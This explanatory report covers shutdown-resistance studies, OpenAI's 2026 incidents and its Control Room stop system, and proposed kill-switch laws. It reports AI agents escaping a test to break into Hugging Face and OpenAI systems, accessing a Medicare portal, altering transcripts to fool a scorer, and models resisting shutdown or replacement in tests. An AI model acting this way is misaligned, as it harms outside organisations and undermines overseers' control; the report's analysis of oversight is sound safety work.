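In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) partly answer the complaint about relying on a single task by testing seven models on several kinds of work. (Thornley is a co-author, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.) Resistance was low overall, but it varied widely between models and tasks, and no model complied every time. Some carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine; their stated reason was to finish their work, and clearer orders won't fix that. But the results also partly support Thorstad, because every model complied less often in at least one setting when it couldn't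 check where the order came from. None of this work involved a catastrophe either.

Developers' reports don't settle the matter. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 drew attention because the model had tried to prevent its own replacement in a fictional scenario. Thorstad treats that only as evidence that some systems may resist in some situations. GPT-6 Astra's better record on security and safety restrictions is only indirect evidence, since a model that respects restrictions may still ignore a stop order. Its reasoning is also harder to read, which is a problem because researchers rely partly on the reasoning text to tell a confused model from one that is putting its task first. OpenAI's 2026 incidents, in which agents exceeded their scope, are a reason not to rely on test results alone.

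### How far the reply to Thorstad goes

The best reply to Thorstad is that he has found gaps in the arguments that shutdown would be difficult, but hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that it would be easy. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who wants to rely on an off switch to prevent a catastrophe for evidence that it will work. Thornley's point about training applies here, because a model may have learned to respect people's wishes in every situation its developers tested, but nobody can yet tell whether that respect is broad or strong enough to hold in a new one.

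The dog also obeys partly because its owner is bigger, holds the lead and buys the food. That makes it a less reassuring example for the shutdown problem, which is about agents powerful enough to interfere with the switch.

Treating a request as a warning works only if the agent trusts the person who makes it. In the disaster example, the request has to raise the agent's estimate of the risk above about 1% for stopping to be the better choice. A request that looks like a routine budget cut might raise it only to 0.2%, and the agent would carry on. The off-switch game has the same weakness. An agent that has watched its supervisors make many mistakes could reasonably conclude that they are wrong more than 18% of the time, or more than 2% if it is very good at its job. An agent about to cause a disaster may also believe that its task is harmless.

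Still, Thorstad seems right that the present evidence doesn't justify confidence in a catastrophe. In the tests, AI systems occasionally failed to stop when little was at stake, and many of those failures can be explained. Anyone who thought shutdown resistance was nearly certain should now be less sure, but the results are a much weaker reason to assume that shutdown will work.

Companies need their switches to work in much smaller emergencies, where even a low rate of non-compliance matters. Suppose an operator orders 100 agents to stop and each complies 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agents are copies of one model, their failures probably won't be independent. The chance that they all stop may then be higher than 37%, but when some fail, many could fail together.

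Making models more obedient also has a drawback. Biyani and colleagues tested forged stop requests without giving the models a way to check them. The models that stopped most readily for real orders tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. An outsider could use that to shut down a hospital's scheduling agent, for example. A compliant model therefore needs a reliable way to tell who is giving the order, and Biyani and colleagues found that models didn't always use such a check even when they had one.

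An operator can avoid much of this by having the harness, the program that calls the model, stop calling it. The model's preferences then matter only if the agent can alter the harness or start another copy of itself elsewhere. An operator therefore depends less on an agent's willingness to stop when the agent has less control over the systems that run it.

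## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the stop system it built after them

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's own servers attacked another company. OpenAI could have cut them off at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. In November it announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Its earlier stops took much longer, but the longest delays of 2026 came before anyone gave an order.

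### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could break into software. In the test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

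Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of these took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

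OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers made up no more than 3.5% of them. Picking out the attackers would have been difficult, but OpenAI could have stopped all the agents and repeated the test later, because they weren't serving customers. Instead it launched more batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents joined the message board.

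Hugging Face contained the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

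Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on an internal system. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, OpenAI reports, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and gained administrator access to a cluster of research machines. This intrusion into OpenAI's own network was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

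On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

OpenAI took longer to contain the models. It blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found. Even though OpenAI controlled the servers, it needed nine days after the first block to find and stop this last version.

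Nothing in OpenAI's timeline shows an agent resisting these shutdowns. The agents did try to alter the records of their own work to fool the automated scorer, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors use. An agent that could change those logs would be much harder to catch.

METR didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of what staff noticed and when comes from OpenAI alone. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI also declined to give members of Congress its incident logs, and that Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

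### Earlier chances to stop

The agents had been misbehaving for weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. The agents kept going, and on 4 July their activity crashed an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with some of its weaknesses fixed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.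 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The staff who let the run continue on 27 June faced a difficult judgement. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an attack could easily look like the test working as intended. Stopping that run also wouldn't have prevented the attack two weeks later, because OpenAI would have launched new runs anyway.

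The restart on 7 July was probably the bigger mistake. OpenAI had interrupted the agents' work and had evidence that they had taken over a service, but it restarted the work before it understood what they had been doing. The fifth step of a stop, staying halted, depends on somebody being responsible for approving the restart. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can approve one.

OpenAI also believes that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors weren't running on these tests, so OpenAI bases this claim on a retrospective trial. By then it had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the trial is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a new kind. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who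 received it had decided differently from the staff on 27 June.

A government order would have faced the same problem. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that covers a "loss-of-control scenario." The bill might have applied here, but officials couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

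### The Medicare portal

Another intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened some private files as well as public ones. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian authorities said the agent hadn't accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal doesn't handle individual medical records or payments.

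OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to report it. The agent had presumably finished its search long before OpenAI noticed, so a kill switch would have had nothing left to stop. One agent opening files is also harder to spot than hundreds of agents crashing a service.

By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems. It expected its review of past activity to take months, so more cases may emerge.

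### The run that didn't stop in September

After the July attack, OpenAI adopted new protocols meant to keep it from losing control of models during training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A harmless incident soon tested these arrangements, on 20 September. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it reached a public chatbot outside its closed environment. It asked for the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05.

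The run should then have stopped automatically, but someone had to stop it by hand at 12:34, about two hours after the 30-minute limit. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that a run the system hadn't stopped was safe to continue. If so, the automatic stop made things worse when it failed, because people had come to rely on it.

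The delays in the three incidents were very different:

| Incident | Until OpenAI noticed | From the alert to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | 54 days | Probably nothing left to stop |
| Hugging Face, July | 7 days 20 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Outside chatbot, September | 12 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |

In July, the alert at OpenAI came about 97% of the way through the time between the agents' first confirmed command on Hugging Face's servers and the first stopped runs. In September, noticing the problem took about 7% of the time, measured from the chatbot's first reply, and most of the delay came from deciding and acting.

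That is a big improvement, but OpenAI may have been lucky to get September's alert. It found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had rated some of them as less serious than they were. Mediafax reports that in some cases, an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had reached an outside service.

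### How Control Room works

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. It had said in August that it was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and Control Room appears to be the result.

The system connects three things. The workload, or job, is the program that a researcher runs, such as a training experiment or a test. The inference engine runs the model on the company's chips and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps a list of jobs and decides which ones may continue to receive output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

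1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code registers with Control Room.
2. Control Room records the job, links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and returns an identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier whenever it asks an inference engine for output.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces the output only if it does.
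5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The next time the engine checks, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine refuses the job.

The job's own code keeps running throughout. Researchers write and run this code themselves, so a stop that relied on it would work only if every team had built the stop in correctly. Control Room acts on the engine instead, so the job gets no more output from the model even if its code is faulty or ignores stop orders. The code may still be useful after the stop, such as for saving the results so far.

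But code that is still running can also carry out the last command it received from the model. A stop also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. After OpenAI halted the July runs, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and rebuild a compromised cluster. By then, agents using a different model had used material that the earlier attackers left behind. Cutting off the earlier attackers' output would not have removed that material.

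Control Room fails safe. An engine needs a current permission to serve a job, so if Control Room goes down, permissions run out and output stops, as with a keep-alive signal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes a mechanism that keeps working even if Control Room goes down, which could suggest that the models keep running. ETV Bharat states more clearly that their output stops.

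The drawback is that one fault can interrupt all the research that depends on the service. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, it would be down for almost nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). Researchers running expensive experiments would then want to bypass it, and any bypass would weaken the stop.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says it takes at most 35 seconds from when Control Room receives a stop order until the job can make no further progress. It attributes the delay to caching, which means storing a recent answer to avoid asking the same question again. Research jobs make a huge number of requests, and checking each one separately would put a heavy load on the service, so an engine can reuse a permission for a short time. If it received one just before the stop order, it can keep serving the job until that permission expires.

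Suppose, as a simplification, that each permission lasts 35 seconds and that different engines renew theirs at unrelated times. A job using one engine would stop after 17.5 seconds on average, because a stop order would typically arrive halfway through the life of a permission. A job using ten engines stops completely only when the last permission expires, which on average takes

35 × 10/11 ≈ 32 seconds.

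Large jobs would therefore usually take close to the maximum. These are also the jobs that can do the most in that time. As an illustration, if 1,200 agents each produced 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, they would produce

1,200 × 50 × 35 = 2,100,000 tokens

before the last one stopped. That is 1,750 tokens per agent, enough for each to write several commands. At the same rate, the agents would produce about 1.2 billion tokens in the five and a half hours between July's alert and the first stopped runs. (Real agents would produce fewer, since they spend part of their time waiting for their tools.)

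A 35-second delay would hardly matter in an attack like July's, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines. But deleting a database or sending a payment can take a single command, and a stop that arrives half a minute later would not prevent it. An agent needs to get permission before taking actions like these.

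OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Having the engines check every request would nearly do this, but it would increase the load, and every brief fault would stop research jobs that can now continue through an outage of a few seconds on stored permissions. Alternatively, Control Room could send stop orders directly to the engines and keep the expiring permissions as a backup in case an order failed to arrive.

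According to ETV Bharat, the engine checks permission before it fulfils a request. To stop a long answer already in progress within the 35 seconds, it would also need a way to cut that answer off.

### What Control Room leaves to people and monitors

Control Room mainly improves the third and fourth of the five steps in a stop, getting the order to the system and making it halt. In July, responders had to find the runs and shut them down across a large research network. A central list of jobs should make that much easier, and might have revealed the version that OpenAI found only on 29 July. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, making these two perfect would raise the chance of a successful stop from 77% to about 86%, with all the remaining failures coming from the other three steps.

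Someone still has to notice a problem before ordering a stop, and that depends on monitoring. On 11 July, a working Control Room would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI would have ordered a stop. On 19 July, it could have made a large difference to OpenAI, because a stop ordered as soon as the alert came in would have ended the runs before the agents read the stored secrets.

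OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. It now requires monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and on any use of tools by Astra-class models.

Control Room can speed up the decision to stop a run if the monitors are allowed to order the stop automatically. In September, a working automatic stop would have ended the run less than 13 minutes after the chatbot's first reply. The monitors will sometimes stop a harmless job, but a research job can usually be repeated, so OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms than a hospital could.

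A stop system that leaves the decision to a person needs a default action in case that person hesitates. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond to an alert. This feature, which resembles the vigilance check on a train, wouldn't have helped in September, because a reviewer saw the alert within three minutes. A better rule would stop the job after 30 minutes unless someone had recorded a reason to think the alert was false. OpenAI already expects its staff to follow roughly that rule, and Control Room could enforce it.

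Whether an experiment stays stopped also depends partly on people. Control Room can block a stopped job indefinitely, but a researcher might restart the same experiment as a new job with a new identifier. The safety case could prevent this if a stop also suspended approval for similar work. Otherwise, OpenAI could repeat its mistake of 7 July even though its stop system is now much better.

### Scope, testing and other developers

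Control Room and its 35-second maximum apply to OpenAI's internal research, not to ChatGPT or the models it sells to other companies. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, OpenAI says its public services are already more centralised and have their own tools for shutting a model down quickly.

Starting with research makes some sense, because the July agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and harness from one of its products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. But the public services have far more users, and OpenAI has given much less detail about how it would stop those services.

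The system also works only on engines that request permission from it, so it can't stop a copy of a model running on someone else's machines.

No outside organisation appears to have tested Control Room, so the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

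An outside test wouldn't be difficult to design. Evaluators could start a harmless job on many engines, order a stop without warning, and measure the time until the last output. They could then disconnect the Control Room service to see whether output stops, and look for research engines that don't check with it. A more demanding test would start with a simulated incident instead of a stop order, to measure how quickly the monitors and staff react as well. September's incident was in effect a test of that kind, and the slowest part came before the stop order, so a test of the switch alone would have missed it.

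Control Room is hard to compare with what other AI developers have, because no other leading developer seems to have published a similarly detailed account of how it stops its own research models. The Indian Express names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike as companies that have developed kill switches, but doesn't explain how they work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. This doesn't establish how quickly Anthropic could stop them.

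The most similar documented system is MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials instead of cutting off the model's output. A company could use both. If it only cut off the output, the agent's code might still use its credentials, and if it only blocked the credentials, the model could keep planning and try any tools that didn't need them.

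## Laws that would require a kill switch

OpenAI built Control Room by choice, since no federal law requires American AI developers to have a working off switch. Several members of Congress want to require one, but they disagree about who should be able to order a shutdown, and when. Sponsors of the best-known proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass it, but the bill might not have covered that attack.

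### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Lieu's website carries a draft dated ten days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The introduced version, H.R. 9917, seems to match the draft on the main points. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill with the same thresholds, reporting deadline, penalties and exclusion for tests.

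A company would have to comply if it meets three conditions. First, it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one. Second, it offers that system to others through an online service or something similar. Third, it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that use or provide such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes would be exempt.

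The $100 million threshold is based on what the computing would cost at US cloud prices, so a developer can't avoid the law by owning its chips. But the amount of computing allowed below the threshold changes with those prices. If renting one chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for about seven months. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing before the law applies. To address this, the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have to consider how capable a system is and how its developer releases the weights.

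The revenue condition would exclude many developers of open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, however capable the model is. Another company that hosts the same model for paying customers might earn enough to meet the condition, but it could stop only the copies on its own servers.

Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The draft doesn't define how a shutdown differs from stopping inference, but a shutdown may also mean ending training and internal use.

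The draft also doesn't set a time limit for a stop or a schedule of tests. European trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year. Under the draft, an AI company could comply with a switch that nobody had ever tested, unless CISA's rules went further. CISA would publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but they would be voluntary.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the ability to slow a system down as a requirement, but the draft only tells the department to consider requiring it.

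### What would count as an incident

The government could order a stop only after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event would qualify, as long as they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend, if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
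- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only one of these types of covered incident requires any harm. Read literally, "loss of control" could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months. If even a tenth of those met the definition, CISA would receive about 20 reports a month on one company's internal agents, and officials would have to pick out the serious ones.

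Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would write the rules on which incidents count. That would let CISA exclude trivial cases, but the draft bill allows it to update only the definitions of the company and the technology.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and CISA would check, for instance by inspecting the site or the system's records. This provides some of the verification that Feldgoise and colleagues want in place before anyone orders a shutdown, but the bill doesn't require the company to work out the method beforehand.

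The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators could then run the model again under controlled conditions to find out what went wrong, and the company could restore its service if the order turned out to be a mistake. But someone could steal the preserved weights or restart the model too soon. The duty also begins only with an order, so it wouldn't stop a company from deleting evidence beforehand.

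A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service offline for a week before the department had to respond. But if asking for reconsideration suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running for that week just by asking. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the draft does not prevent that court from suspending the order.

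Most violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the rules on emergency orders up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, the larger fine would be about 15 times what it earned from the system each day. It would deter a bigger company less. The maximum fine over a year is

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion,

so a company earning more than that from the system would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The fine isn't the only sanction, since the Attorney General could ask a federal court to intervene.

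The fines also have a large gap. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, the bill would treat the violation as if it hadn't happened. This makes sense for a fault that engineers find in a routine test, but the clause has no exception for emergencies. If a company's switch failed when the government ordered a stop, the company could repair it within 30 days and argue that it owed nothing, instead of up to $600 million (30 × $20 million).

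CISA could subpoena documents and testimony. It would have been able to demand the kind of incident logs that OpenAI declined to give members of Congress, although the public couldn't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the attack. Tom's Hardware doubts this in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, because the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes tests. OpenAI described the attack as part of an internal evaluation that prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation.

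The mismatch may be due to timing, because the draft is from 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The drafters were probably thinking of tests in which a developer provokes bad behaviour to study it. Developers would run fewer of these tests if they faced an emergency order each time they managed to provoke it. But the sponsors left the exclusion in when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

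There is a reasonable argument that it wouldn't apply. The draft defines red-teaming as structured, adversarial testing that simulates real-world conditions in a controlled environment to find a system's flaws. Once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, they had left the controlled environment and were attacking a real company. On this reading, OpenAI's test was red-teaming until the agents escaped, and what they did afterwards was an incident.

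OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", a phrase the draft doesn't define. A test whose containment has failed might still count as structured testing even if it is no longer red-teaming. That reading seems weaker, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part and its servers weren't part of any test. Still, an official responding to an emergency shouldn't have to settle the question first. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects any person or computer outside the test.

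Broadband Breakfast raises a second difficulty. It describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, whereas the attack began with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The draft's wording is broader. Offering a system to others is a condition for being a covered *company*, and OpenAI probably met it through the models it was already selling. The definition of a covered *technology* includes only the $100 million computing threshold, so an unreleased model could be covered if it cost enough to develop. However, the bill's heading refers to "deployment corrections", which suggests that its drafters had released systems in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part in the attack.

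If the test exclusion didn't apply, the attack would fit best under loss of control, because the agents were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored, a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. Nobody died, and no one has shown that the damage came to $100 million.

### An order only after the fact

Even on the reading most favourable to the government, an order would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The draft allows an order only if an incident "has occurred", and officials would usually depend on the company to report it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were responsible, and it would then have had until 4 August to report. By 29 July it had shut down the last related version of the model that it found, so it could have met the deadline and still reported too late for the government to stop anything.

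In this case the government wouldn't have had to wait, since OpenAI went public on 21 July. An order that day might have shortened the eight days OpenAI still needed to find the remaining models.

Officials would have needed a much earlier warning to prevent the attack. On 4 July, the agents took over an internal service at OpenAI. The exclusion would almost certainly have covered this, because it happened inside the company's own network during a test. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI's report would have been due on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 15-day reporting deadline can help with long investigations, but it is too slow to stop an agent that can do its damage in a weekend.

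The sponsors' other example matches the bill even less closely. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Department export controls took effect on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

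Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of export law, and it was imprecise. But a method of bypassing safeguards isn't a covered incident under the bill. Nobody had died, the model hadn't hidden anything from a monitor, and a model that follows a user's harmful request isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The bill would have required Anthropic to be able to suspend a risky pattern of use, but it is unclear whether it would have let the government order a suspension before someone used the method to cause harm.

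Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft uses similar words only to describe the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. Requiring the government to wait for an incident protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it also means that someone must be harmed before the government can act.

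### Who should hold the switch

Other proposals give the decision to different people and allow it at different times:

| Measure | Who could order a stop | When | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, while one sponsor rewrites it |
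| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer sees fit | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Under conditions in its own safety plan | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | When that person sees a need | In law, with its main duties postponed |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would leave the seller to decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Anews reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul argued that the requirement was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software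 that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, and Kennedy rejected that as a delay.

Paul's objection is a good argument for a narrow definition. Under the House bill's thresholds, the maker of an ordinary prescription tool wouldn't need a kill switch for it. But the tool might stop working if it depended on a large model that the government shut down, so a narrow law could still affect his doctors.

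A developer knows its own system and can act without first persuading a government department. But it loses revenue when it stops a popular product, and it may be embarrassed to admit why. Government officials have less reason to protect the company's sales but know much less about its systems. The July attack doesn't favour either side of this argument, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew in time that there was anything to stop.

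Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate addresses the wrong problem and would rather see mandatory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He said AI systems can't yet seize computers by themselves and resist being shut down, and that the discussion shows how "nontechnical" some people are. He is right that monitoring would have done more in July than a new switch, but his description of the technology is too reassuring. OpenAI's agents did take control of machines without permission, though there is no sign that they resisted shutdown.

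The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what Gates wants. The bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and withdrawing their access. If the guidelines had let Hugging Face identify the agents' owner by 16 July, when it announced the breach, OpenAI could have started looking four days earlier. But an agent that has escaped its owner's controls might not carry valid identification, so the guidelines would help most with agents whose operators cooperate.

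### Acting before the harm

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the government stop an AI model before anyone is hurt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model if its development, deployment or internal use presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

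This power covers internal use, including tests of unreleased models, so it avoids both of the House kill-switch bill's difficulties with the July attack. But the attack might not have met the other half of the condition, because it would be hard to show that agents that had broken into one company were about to cause a catastrophe. Officials would have based that judgement on whatever OpenAI had told them, and OpenAI itself didn't know about the attack until 20 July.

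The bill's requirements for audits and incident reports would probably matter more in most cases. An outside auditor who saw the records of 4 July might have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests. Congress could combine the two bills by allowing action on imminent risk in the worst cases and setting a lower threshold for action after an incident.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place. According to Crowell & Moring, one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is that a system can keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The bill aims to keep such systems from being released, instead of relying on a switch that could fail. But someone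 would have to test for this ability before release, and the results of existing shutdown resistance tests vary with the task and the wording of the shutdown order.

### California's two attempts

California came close to requiring kill switches in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of a very large model before they began training it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some models that others built from them. The shutdown had to stop training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer couldn't have stopped those.

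The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for such a model. This would have provided a second way to stop the model if the developer's own shutdown mechanism had failed.

SB 1047 would have applied regardless of whether a model was on sale or how much it earned, so a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face would have needed an off switch if it was large enough. That requirement alone would have changed little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. The bill's requirement that developers write down in advance when they would order a full shutdown might have helped more, because OpenAI's on-call staff had no such clear rule when they let a run continue on 27 June.

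Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it would give people a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. H.R. 9917 is open to the first criticism because its thresholds are also based on money, though it lets CISA revise them every year.

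Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require a kill switch. The House bill has the same 15-day limit but no shorter one for urgent cases.

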